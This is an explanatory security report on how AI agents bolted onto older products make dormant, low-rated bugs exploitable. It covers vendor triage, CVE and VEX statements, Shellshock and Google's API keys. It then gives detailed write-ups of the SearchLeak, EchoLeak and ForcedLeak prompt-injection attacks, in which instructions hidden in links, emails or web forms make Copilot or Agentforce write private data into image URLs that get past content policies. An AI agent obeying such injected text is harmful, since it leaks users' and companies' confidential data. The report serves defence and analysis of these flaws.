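# How adding an AI agent to existing software changes which old bugs can be exploited

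## Old software, AI agents and how bugs are rated

*The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), from TrendAI ZDI, a programme that buys reports of unknown flaws, describes a flaw in Excel that Microsoft patched that month. It was a simple bug of a common web type, but an attacker could have used it to make Excel's AI agent, Copilot, send a user's data out over the network. Large, old programs tend to contain many bugs that their makers know about but haven't fixed, because nobody could do much with them. Adding an AI agent may give attackers what they needed to exploit these bugs, because the agent reads text that outsiders wrote, acts with the user's permissions, and can often reach the network.

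Following how this happens requires knowing how software companies rate and repair flaws and how an agent carries out a request. This report is about agents attached to a product, not AI that people use to search for bugs. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes much the same distinction between the security of agents themselves and the use of agents for security work.

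### From a report to a patch

A vendor (the company that makes the product) usually learns of a flaw through a report from an outside researcher, a customer or its own staff. The vendor's security team first triages the report, which means reproducing the problem, working out what an attacker could gain from it and rating its severity. Microsoft (2018) described checking every report against a "bug bar", a written list of example flaws graded as critical, important, moderate or low.

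In its bar for Windows, Microsoft rates a flaw as critical if it lets an outsider run code on someone's computer without any warning or prompt. A Word document that crashes the whole machine is moderate, and a picture that crashes only the photo viewer is low. The rating also depends on how much the victim has to do. Clicking a link in an email counts as ordinary use, but the rating may drop if the victim has to type in a web address or click through a warning. If a flaw can combine with something the product does by design to produce a worse class of flaw, the team gives it the worse rating. That rule appears to cover a bug that becomes dangerous through an agent working as intended, provided the people doing the triage know what the agent can do.

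The vendor then uses the severity rating to help decide whether to fix the flaw now. For Windows, Microsoft asks whether the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature, and whether it is severe enough to justify a security update or published guidance. (A security boundary separates parts of a system that have different levels of trust, such as two users of one computer, or a website and the files on the visitor's machine.) If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to act. If either is no, by default it considers a fix only for the next version of Windows, though it allows exceptions. A vendor can also close a report outright, for instance because the behaviour is intentional or because it gives an attacker nothing.

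Customers don't have to install fixes for cloud services, because the vendor can repair its own servers. Apart from the Office and Excel flaws, all the bugs Microsoft rated critical in March 2026 were in cloud services, and TrendAI ZDI noted that Microsoft had already dealt with them by the time it published the list.

### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Flaws that become public normally get a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people can be sure they are discussing the same bug. Many of the organisations that assign these numbers are vendors, which number flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), the vendor usually gets the first chance to decide whether a reported problem is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or does not respond within 72 hours,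 a supervising organisation decides instead.

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness, or a combination of weaknesses, that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, secrets leak, data changes or the service stops). Behaviour with no security impact should not count, but the rules allow for an impact that appears later, since changes over time may amount to new vulnerabilities. One of the program's examples is faster computers, which made old encryption methods insecure even though the methods themselves had not changed. Adding an agent to an old product is arguably a similar change, but the published examples concern only cryptography and unencrypted connections, and the rule says "MAY", so nobody is required to go back and check.

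The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical, according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The base score, the one people normally quote, reflects characteristics of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether a user has to do something first, and how much data it exposes. Separate "environmental" metrics cover the effect on a particular organisation. NVD does not fill these in, so whoever runs the software has to. NVD also warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

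A vendor's severity grade can differ from the CVSS band. Microsoft graded the Excel flaw critical but scored it 7.5, which CVSS counts as high. NVD scored it 4.7, or medium, according to the copy of its record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

Second scores of this kind are becoming rarer. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, used to try to analyse and score every CVE itself. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind (NIST, 2026). Since April 2026 it has prioritised flaws that meet certain criteria, and it no longer routinely adds a score where the numbering organisation has already provided one. For many flaws, the vendor's score will now be the only one. AI tools that find bugs will increase submissions further, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat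 on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026).

### Why minor flaws pile up

Vendors reasonably focus on the most harmful flaws, because every repair takes engineering time and testing and may break something customers rely on. Microsoft's criteria for Windows set no deadline for fixing a flaw that doesn't meet the bar, and don't require it to be rated again when the product gains a new feature. After twenty years of such decisions, a program can contain many unfixed flaws.

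By default, Microsoft does not issue updates for ways around its "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but are not guaranteed to stop them. These features include the prompt that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, and the random placement of programs in memory, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where code and data will be. Microsoft argues that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw that crosses a real security boundary, or some trick such as deceiving the user. This argument no longer applies once the attacker has one of these.

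A low rating rests on a similar assumption. In Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System*, "low" means that the characteristics of the affected component comprehensively mitigate the impact. The rating therefore depends partly on what the component was like when the bug was triaged. Microsoft publishes a separate index of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, but that forecast covers only the first thirty days after an update, so it is of little help if an agent is added two years later.

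Outsiders cannot easily tell how many reported flaws vendors have deferred. The CVE Program urges vendors to disclose flaws that could cause significant harm or that require other people to act, and leaves disclosure of the rest to their discretion. It also forbids them to assign a CVE ID to a flaw they do not intend to publish, unless it is already public or soon will be. If a vendor defers a report without disclosing the flaw, there may therefore be no public record of it. The one backlog that outsiders can roughly gauge is NIST's, which moved unanalysed entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, but those flaws are awaiting analysis, and many may have patches.

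Some types of flaws attract little interest even when vendors fix them. Adobe's largest update of March 2026 covered 33 numbered flaws in one product, and TrendAI ZDI called them "not too exciting" because they were simple bugs of the same type as the one in Excel.

### One request through an agent

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to search mail, write a file or fetch a web page. The ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in July 2025 had a web browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

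Suppose that an office worker asks the agent in her mail program to find this week's invoices and add up what the company owes. A typical product would handle the request like this:

1. The program sends her request to the model, together with the vendor's standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured message that names the mail search tool and the terms to search for.
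3. Ordinary software runs the tool. It needs somebody's permissions to do so, and commonly uses hers, which means that the search covers every message she could open herself.
4. The search results go back to the model as more text. This is where outside text enters. Suppliers wrote the invoices, and anybody who has her address could have sent a message that turns up in the search.
5. The model may go on to call other tools, perhaps to open an attachment or check a supplier's web page (outside text again), or to write the total into a spreadsheet. Each result goes back to it in the same way.
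6. Once the model has produced a final answer, the program displays it, often as formatted text with links and images that her browser may load from the network.

She sees only the first and last steps. If something in the fourth step changes what the agent does in the fifth, she may see no sign of it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as instructions. It is possible because the model receives the vendor's rules, the user's request and the supplier's email as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow. Xu and colleagues call this failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse." An ordinary mail program displays a message and the reader decides whether to act on any request in it, but an agent can read the message and carry out the request itself.

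An attack is an indirect prompt injection when the attacker's text arrives inside something the agent retrieves. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as carriers. For old software, the indirect form matters most because the attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the model, only a way to leave text where the agent will read it.

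As of late 2026, no method reliably prevents prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a community organisation that publishes standard lists of software risks, called it an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a September survey, still lists hostile instructions in natural language as an open challenge.

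The models have become much harder to fool, though. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its models and train them to resist, partly because its latest models had already mastered the common tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for two models updated in October, includes prompt injection tests. The Chinese journalist 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80% on indirect prompt injection.

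If Sol's score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 3 in 100 got through. An attacker can send 24 emails for almost no money, and if each were an independent attempt of the same quality, the chance of at least one success would then be roughly even. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent (a model that resists one message will probably resist a near copy) and a product can have other safeguards around the model.

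More training of the same kind may not close the gap either. In November, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported a finding that training on more injection attacks had made agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger set of attacks may contain the same attack many times over. This is consistent with OpenAI's results if the variety of attacks helps more than their number. When adding an agent to a product, it is safest to assume that some injected text will get through.

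### Four terms from web security

How much harm follows depends on the rest of the product, including any older web flaws in it. Singh and colleagues argue that language models act as intermediaries, which can carry familiar web flaws across the boundary between a user's browser and a company's servers and make them worse. Two kinds of flaw and two kinds of defence recur in the published cases.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an outsider's code run inside a trusted page. If a shop's website displays customer reviews without filtering them, code hidden in a review will run in the browser of every shopper who opens the page, and can read what the shopper sees there.

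Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an outsider make a server fetch an address they choose. For example, a chat service that builds link previews has this flaw if an outsider can paste in the address of the company's internal payroll page, which they can't reach themselves, and the server fetches it.

A content security policy (CSP) is a web page's set of rules for which addresses the browser may load content from. For example, a bank might allow images only from its own servers. If someone then adds an image from another site to the page, the browser won't request it.

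An allowlist is a list of addresses or senders that a program trusts. A phone set to ring only for saved contacts uses an allowlist, but it will also ring when a stranger calls from a contact's phone.

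## What makes a bug dormant and what makes it exploitable

Exploitability, meaning whether and how easily an attacker can use a flaw, depends on both the flaw and its surroundings, so it can rise or fall while the faulty code stays the same. Suppose a chat service has a bug that makes it fetch any address pasted into it. If its server sits inside a company's network, an outsider may be able to use the bug to read the payroll page. If the server can open only public websites, the outsider gains almost nothing, because anyone can visit those sites directly.

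### Four preconditions

Before a flaw can do harm, certain things have to be true of the product around it. Four of these preconditions recur in the published cases, and the link preview bug needs all of them:

1. An outsider's input reaches the flaw. Strangers can post links in the chat.
2. The input steers what happens. The server fetches whatever address the message contains, and doesn't check it against a fixed list.
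3. The affected component holds useful authority. The server can open internal pages that the outsider can't.
4. The result can get out or take effect. The preview shows the outsider part of the page, or the fetch itself changes something on the internal network.

A bug is dormant when at least one of the four is missing. The company might run this chat service for years without trouble because only its own staff can post links, or the preview shows just a generic icon. A security team that rated the bug "low" for that reason would have been right at the time.

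A bug generally can't be exploited if any precondition is missing, however fully the others are met. A single new feature can therefore make a harmless bug serious by supplying the last missing precondition, but if two were missing and the feature supplies only one, the bug stays dormant. A precondition can also be partly met. For example, an agent that resists most injected instructions still gives an outsider some control over what happens.

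Strictly speaking, authority affects impact (how much harm follows once an attacker uses a flaw) more than exploitability, and CVSS scores the two separately. The difference matters less in triage, because a bug that anyone can trigger but that gives them nothing is as easy to postpone as one that nobody can reach.

An agent can supply any of the four preconditions, or several at once. Whether this makes a particular bug exploitable depends on which preconditions the bug was missing. Researchers have formally studied how combinations of preconditions become unsafe.

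### Flaws that were never dormant

The term "dormant bug" is useful only for flaws that were in the product before the agent was added and that its maker would have recognised as mistakes, even if minor ones. Without these limits, almost any behaviour could be called a bug waiting for the right conditions.

Dormant bugs do not include flaws introduced with the agent. Suppose developers write a new file tool for an agent and forget to limit which folders it can write to. That mistake is exploitable from the first day, and removing the agent would remove it. Ordinary testing of new code is the way to catch it.

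Features that work as their makers intended don't count either. For example, many mail programs can load images from the web, and many code editors run a project's build commands on request. Such features may become dangerous once an agent can trigger them, but they won't appear in the vendor's old bug reports, because nobody had a reason to report them. The distinction isn't always clear, since a vendor may close a report as intended behaviour while the person who filed it still considers the behaviour a flaw.

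A bug can be dormant or exploitable whether or not anybody knows about it. An unknown bug may meet all four preconditions for years before somebody notices it. This makes bug reports that follow an agent's launch harder to interpret. If a researcher finds an old bug a month after the launch, the agent may have made it exploitable, or may only have drawn researchers to a part of the product they had ignored. Telling which requires working out what an attacker could have done with the bug the day before the launch.

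### Shellshock and Therac-25

Old bugs became exploitable in this way long before AI agents. Shellshock, for example, was a bug in Bash, the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux computers. Programs on these systems pass each other small named pieces of text called environment variables. From 1989, one copy of Bash could use such a variable to pass a function (a reusable set of commands) to another copy. A mistake in the code that read these variables made the receiving copy also run any commands that came after the function.

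At first the bug gave attackers little extra authority, because anyone who could set Bash's environment variables could normally already run commands under the same account.

Around 1993, web servers began to use the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), in which the server starts a separate program to handle a request and passes it details of the request in environment variables. Some of those details, such as the name of the visitor's browser, are text sent by the visitor's computer. If the program was a Bash script or started Bash, a stranger's text could now reach the bug, and any commands in that text ran with the web server's permissions. CGI worked as designed, and the faulty code in Bash had not changed.

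Besides web servers, the NVD's entry for Shellshock lists remote logins that restrict a user to one fixed command, and software that connects a computer to a network. In each case, one party sets the environment variables, and Bash then runs with permissions that party lacks.

The bug was largely dormant for about four years, then exploitable but apparently unknown for about twenty-one years. Stéphane Chazelas, a Unix specialist, found it in September 2014, and attackers were using it within about a day of its publication. The NVD gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

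The first patch was incomplete, and researchers found related bugs within days. A later patch by Florian Weimer of Red Hat made Bash accept functions only from variables with specially marked names, which a web server would not create from a visitor's request. Text from a web request could no longer reach the code that read functions, even if that code contained more bugs. Removing this precondition was safer than relying on having found every bug.

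Removing a safeguard can expose a dormant bug, just as adding a feature can. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, reused software from an earlier model, the Therac-20, whose hardware interlocks had prevented software errors from harming patients. Its maker left those interlocks out and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).

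### Google's API keys

A recent case is harder to fit to the definition, because it's debatable whether there was a flaw to begin with. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests to an online service. For more than ten years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets. A website that displayed a map had to include its key in the page, where any visitor could copy it. Google used the key to identify which customer's project to bill, and did not intend it to protect anything private.

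Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by the security company Truffle Security in February 2026, reported that some of these keys now also worked for the Gemini API, the service through which programs use Google's AI models. This happened in three steps:

1. A developer created a key for Maps and put it in a web page, as Google's instructions said to do.
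2. Later, perhaps years later, somebody switched on the Gemini API for the same project, for instance to try out an internal prototype.
3. The old key began to work for Gemini, and Google did not warn the developer.

Anyone who copied such a key from the page could read files the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini, run up charges on the owner's account, or use up its quota so that the owner's AI services stopped working.

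Leon argues that the order of events makes this a privilege escalation (somebody gains permissions they shouldn't have) and not a misconfiguration by the customer, and Willison (2026) repeats the argument. It is mostly convincing, although PPC Land (2026) points out that Google's Maps instructions reminded developers to restrict a key before using it in production. A key restricted to Maps would not have worked for Gemini. But new keys were unrestricted by default, so they worked for every service switched on in the project, including services added later.

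#### What the scan measured

To find out how common the problem was, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That edition covers 2.29 billion pages, according to PPC Land. Truffle Security found 2,863 live keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself.

Willison explains that the researchers tested the keys by requesting Gemini's list of available models, which reveals nothing about the customer. The test therefore showed that 2,863 keys gave access to Gemini, but not how many of the projects behind them held private files. An attacker could presumably have used most of the keys to run up charges.

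One of Google's own keys is the clearest evidence that old keys had gained new powers. Internet Archive copies show that the key had been on a Google product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, so nobody could have created it for Gemini.

The true number of exposed keys was probably higher, because Common Crawl covers only part of the web and doesn't include mobile apps. PPC Land reports that Quokka, a mobile security firm, scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys in 39.5% of them, with more than 35,000 different keys. Those figures include every Google key found, whether or not Gemini would have accepted it.

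#### Was this a dormant bug?

Three of the four preconditions were there from the start. Any visitor could copy a key and send Google a request with it, the request determined what Google's servers did, and the answer went back to the sender. Switching on Gemini added the fourth, useful authority. Before that, a stranger could use a copied key to make map requests at the owner's expense, but the bug still counted as dormant because the definition requires only that it do little harm.

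The definition also requires an existing flaw. Putting a Maps key in a web page was an intended use, so it doesn't qualify. The unrestricted default is a better candidate, because it gave a key made for one purpose access to every service the project might add later. Leon classes it as an insecure default, and it was a poor design even while all the services involved were low-risk.

Google's staff disagreed at first about whether there was a flaw. Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. In early December, after Leon's team supplied examples from Google's websites, Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug and raised its severity. In January it classified the problem as a privilege escalation. The first reply was understandable, because each part worked as designed and the danger was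 visible only to someone who considered the old keys and the new service together.

PPC Land also mentions a possible dormant bug that is more ordinary. Developers can restrict a key so that it works only from certain websites, but outsiders can get around the restriction. Someone reportedly told Google about this in 2024, and Google closed the report without a fix. If this account from an online discussion is right, the restriction was faulty all along, and the fault mattered more once the same key could open private files. Closed reports like this one are worth re-examining when a vendor adds an AI service.

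Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites reports of a $10,000 bill for a small Canadian business, $82,000 in charges within 48 hours for one developer, and $1 million for another. The developer with the $82,000 bill normally spent $180 a month, according to PPC Land. These are the customers' own accounts, and they don't establish that each stolen key started as a Maps key, since a thief could run up the same bill with a key that its owner made for Gemini and accidentally leaked.

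#### Google's repair

Google first blocked known exposed keys from using Gemini. From 7 May 2026, it also blocked unrestricted keys that had gone unused for a long time. On 19 June, the Gemini API stopped accepting all unrestricted keys (Google, 2026). New keys from AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers, are now "authorization keys". Each acts under a specific identity with its own permissions and, by default, works only with Gemini.

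As a further step, Google planned for the Gemini API to refuse all keys of the older type, including restricted ones, in September 2026. It is unclear whether this cut-off took effect. Google's documentation still described it as upcoming in early September. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a security company's guide that draws on Google's documentation, was last updated on 29 November and mentions only the refusal of unrestricted keys. This is only weak evidence that the cut-off was delayed, because the guide may have left it out.

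The June change already blocks the route Leon described, so a key made for Maps no longer gains access to Gemini just because a colleague switches Gemini on. A developer can still create the problem deliberately or carelessly, at least if Google has not yet made the September change. Abbi Labs warns that AI coding tools sometimes reuse a public key for Gemini and add Gemini to the key's list of allowed services.

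Google took away the authority that Maps keys had gained. The keys are still public, and millions of web pages did not have to change. The later Bash patch similarly kept outside text away from the code that read functions.

The attacker in this case copies a key and sends ordinary requests to the Gemini API, which is not an agent. The attack doesn't require misleading a model or planting text for one to read, so the case provides no evidence about prompt injection. It is good evidence that a new AI service can supply a missing precondition for attacking something years old, and that the vendor may not notice. Any new service, with or without AI, would have caused much the same problem if it held private data and accepted the old keys.

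### VEX statements

Vendors usually don't publish their reasons for leaving a flaw unfixed, but there is a standard way to do so. Most software products contain third-party components. When a flaw in one of these components gets a CVE number, customers' scanning tools flag every product that includes the component, even though many of those products never use the faulty part. To prevent needless alarm, a supplier can issue a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which is a machine-readable declaration of whether a particular flaw affects a particular product.

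The supplier can declare the product affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. For "not affected", the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published five standard reasons. Adding an agent could undermine some of them much more easily than others:

| Supplier's reason | How an agent could make it false |
|---|---|
| The product doesn't contain the component | The agent's own software includes the component |
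| The product contains the component, but without the faulty code | The agent's own software includes a version with the faulty code |
| The product never runs the faulty code | One of the agent's tools runs it |
| An attacker can't control the faulty code | The agent passes outside text to it |
| Built-in protections stop an attack | The agent works from inside those protections |

If a product doesn't contain the faulty code, it doesn't have the bug. If the supplier instead says that the product never runs the code, that attackers can't control it, or that other protections stop them, the supplier is in effect calling the bug dormant and naming the missing precondition for exploitation.

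Suppose a reporting program has a component that mishandles one type of file. The supplier declares that attackers can't control the faulty code, because only administrators can load such files. If the supplier then adds an agent that opens email attachments with the same component, that reason no longer holds, even though the component and its CVE entry haven't changed, because an attacker can now email such a file to the agent.

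In principle, the supplier should then issue a new statement, since VEX statements carry dates and usually name the product versions they cover. But an old statement can easily remain in use after the reason for it no longer holds. The supplier of a cloud product may switch on an agent without giving customers a new version number. A customer may also connect an agent from a different company, and the original supplier may never find out. CISA's minimum requirements for VEX include a date of issue but not an expiry date. Scanning tools that accept the old statement will typically keep hiding the warning, so nothing prompts the customer to look again.

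Even so, a published reason is easier to recheck than a private one. Before adding an agent, a supplier can search its VEX statements for reasons that depend on how the product behaves and test whether each still holds. For flaws it put off fixing without such a statement, it has to use old triage notes, if anyone kept them, to work out which precondition was missing.

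## Small web flaws that became ways out for data

The last of the four preconditions is that the result of an attack can get out or take effect. An attacker who wants data needs egress, which is any route by which data can leave a system over the network. Old software tends to have many small egress routes, and most do little harm because an outsider cannot put anything valuable into them. An agent, however, can look up private data and copy it into such a route.

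Four public cases from 2025 and 2026 combine a web flaw with an agent in roughly this way. Researchers explained three of them in detail (SearchLeak, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak), and in all three an image URL carried the data out. Much less is public about the fourth, the Excel flaw.

### How a picture can carry data out

When a web page includes a picture stored on another server, the browser requests it by sending that server the picture's address. Servers normally log the requested addresses, so whoever runs the server can read anything the address contains, even if the picture doesn't exist. Companies that send marketing emails use the same mechanism to learn who opened an email, by giving the picture in each copy a slightly different address.

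An attacker who can add an image to someone else's page, but can't run code there, gains little. They may learn that someone opened the page and roughly where that person was. But they have to write the image's address in advance, so it can contain only what they already know. To send out the page's private contents, they would normally also need a cross-site scripting flaw, which would let their code read the contents and add them to the address.

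With an agent, the attacker may not need any code. A few sentences of ordinary English can get the agent to search a mailbox, pick out a message and write part of it into a web address.

### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which employees use to search their company's emails, meetings and files in ordinary language. If an employee clicked a link prepared by an attacker, Copilot would search the employee's data and send some of it to the attacker. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that screen links for phishing were unlikely to stop it, according to the security news site The Hacker News.

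The attack relied on three weaknesses:

1. **Copilot took search text as instructions.** A link to the search page could include a query, and Copilot ran that query as soon as the page opened. It treated the text as instructions to follow as well as words to look for. An attacker could therefore write the instructions into a link, and the employee didn't have to type anything.
2. **The page displayed output before making it safe.** An answer from Copilot might contain HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, including pictures. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such code into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived, and requested any picture immediately. By the time the safeguard ran, the request had already gone. This is a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of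 two events happens first.
3. **A trusted Bing service fetched outside addresses.** The page's content security policy stopped the browser from loading pictures from unknown websites, but it allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search can look up a picture by its address, and Bing's own server fetches the picture to do so. The attacker's instructions made Copilot write a picture request to Bing that contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the stolen text inside it. The browser permitted the request to Bing, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server. The policy had no effect on that last request, because it came from Bing's server and not from the browser.

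In the demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email. Subject lines sometimes contain one-time sign-in codes, which are often valid for a few minutes, and a script monitoring the attacker's server could use one before anybody noticed. Copilot could open whatever the employee could, so an attacker could also get any meeting notes, salary lists and acquisition plans that the company had stored where Copilot could search.

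The first weakness is a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's text arrives where the employee's own request normally goes, rather than in a document the agent retrieves. A model trained to ignore instructions in emails and web pages would probably still have followed this text, because it is designed to follow the user's requests.

Varonis had used the same technique in an earlier attack, Reprompt, on the consumer version of Copilot. It took details such as the user's name, their location and events mentioned in past chats, and it kept running after the user closed the chat (Ars Technica, *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*, 2026). The researchers were surprised that the technique also worked on the business product, which was supposed to have extra safeguards.

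#### Were all three weaknesses necessary?

Varonis argues that its attack on Copilot needed all three weaknesses. Without the first, an attacker could not have put HTML of their choice into Copilot's answer. Without the race condition, the safeguard would have neutralised the HTML, and without Bing, the content security policy would have blocked the request. The argument is convincing for this attack, because each weakness got it past a different obstacle. Other attacks don't necessarily need the same three, since EchoLeak got past similar obstacles a year earlier using different flaws.

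Varonis also claims more broadly that AI can open new paths to familiar bugs "that were previously unexploitable in each context". This fits Bing's image search fairly well. An outsider could always ask Bing to fetch an address on the outsider's own server, but would learn only what they had written into the address. The agent had permission to obtain private text and could put that text in the address.

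Varonis classifies the Bing service's behavior as server-side request forgery, but it is debatable whether the service had a flaw. It is meant to fetch pictures from web addresses, and it contacted only a public server that the attacker already controlled. The clearer mistake was in the Copilot page's policy, which allowed pictures from Bing even though anyone could use Bing to pass a request on to another website.

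The claim fits the race condition less well. Bugs of this type have been well known for years, but this one was in the display of Copilot's answers, so it can't be older than those answers and was never dormant.

#### The repair

Microsoft published its notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published the details. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, had already fixed it on its own servers, and knew of no attacks that used it.

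The notice describes the flaw in one sentence, as a form of command injection, and doesn't explain the fix. Microsoft may have fixed one of the three weaknesses or all of them. If it changed only the way Copilot handles search text, the next successful injection could send data out by the same route.

Varonis recommends making output safe as the browser displays it, and checking allowlists for websites whose servers fetch user-supplied addresses. Both measures would help even when an injection succeeds. Customers have fewer options because they can't alter Microsoft's page. The Hacker News suggests that they watch for Copilot search links with HTML or encoded text in the query, and reduce how much data Copilot indexes.

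### EchoLeak, the forerunner

In the EchoLeak attack, security researchers at Aim Labs used an ordinary email to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user having to click anything (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email them. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it searched for relevant material and might retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put the most sensitive information it had retrieved into the address of a picture in its answer.

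Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the researchers got past each one:

- A filter looked for injected instructions in incoming text. It missed the email because the instructions appeared to be for the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
- Another filter removed links and pictures from outside websites before the employee saw the answer. It recognised the usual way of writing them but not a less common one.
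- The page's content security policy blocked pictures from unknown websites. The researchers searched the list of trusted websites for a service that would pass a request on. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams, Microsoft's chat product, worked without any such step.
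- Copilot normally names the sources it used. The email included an instruction that kept Copilot from naming it.

The Teams service played the same role here as Bing did in SearchLeak. It would fetch any address it received, which had been of little use to an outsider who had no secret to put in the address. Copilot supplied the secret, and the request went through because the page trusted Teams. As far as Ravia's team knew, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

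Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the timeline from public material. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, again on its own servers. The details became public on 11 June, the day Microsoft issued its notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft's changes reportedly included removing pictures and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and adding an option to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work.

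Ravia published the full list of websites that the Copilot page trusted for pictures, and Bing was on it. A year later, Varonis used Bing to get data out of Copilot's search page. So whatever Microsoft did about the Teams service, it left at least one other trusted website that would pass requests on. This mistake is easy to make because an allowlist names whole websites, while the risk comes from individual services on them. A site as large as Bing has many services, probably run by different teams from the one that wrote the list.

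Reddy and Gujral also compared possible defences. They expected that strict limits on where the page can send requests would stop the automatic leak. They thought that marking outside text so the model could distinguish it from internal text would not have been enough, although it should make the model less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. They based these judgements on reasoning and ran no experiments. Their view is plausible because limits on requests still work after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

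### ForcedLeak

A trusted website can also become dangerous when its owner changes. In 2025, the company Noma Security found ForcedLeak, which affected Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, and Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents.

A company that uses Salesforce can put a form on its public website for people interested in its products. Salesforce stores each completed form as a "lead", or potential customer, for the sales staff to follow up. Anyone can fill in the form, and its description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, according to a Varonis article on the case. That is plenty of room for instructions that look like business text.

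According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack began when an outsider submitted a form with instructions in the description. Later, as part of normal work, an employee asked the agent to deal with the new lead. The agent read the description and followed the instructions. It looked up information about leads in the company's records and put that information into the address of an image.

Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the picture, but its allowlist included an expired domain that anyone could buy for about $5. Willison's *ForcedLeak* describes how Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the stolen data in their server's log.

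On its own, the expired domain let its new owner supply pictures to Salesforce pages. To steal records, the owner also needed a way to place a picture in a page and put private data in its address. The mistake weakened a safeguard but gave an attacker nothing directly, much like the bypasses of "defense-in-depth" features that Microsoft doesn't normally patch in Windows. The agent could both place the picture and put private data in its address, and outsiders could steer the agent through the public form.

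ForcedLeak involves a plainer mistake than SearchLeak or EchoLeak. The Bing and Teams services used in those attacks were working as designed, but nobody would choose to trust a domain that any stranger can buy. If the domain expired before Salesforce connected agents to these pages, it was a dormant bug in the strict sense. If it expired afterwards, the product became unsafe simply by ageing, with the agent already in place. A routine check that the company or its partners still owned every domain on the list would have caught the problem in either case, and would have required no knowledge of AI.

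#### The repair

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce put its main new protection in place on 8 September, six weeks after the report, and the case became public on 25 September. These dates come from ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its content security policy. It then began checking the addresses its agents produce against a list of trusted ones, so that an agent can't send data to an unknown website. Salesforce's alert to customers, quoted by The Hacker News, described this as a protection for data "after a successful prompt injection", so the company was evidently planning for some injections to succeed.

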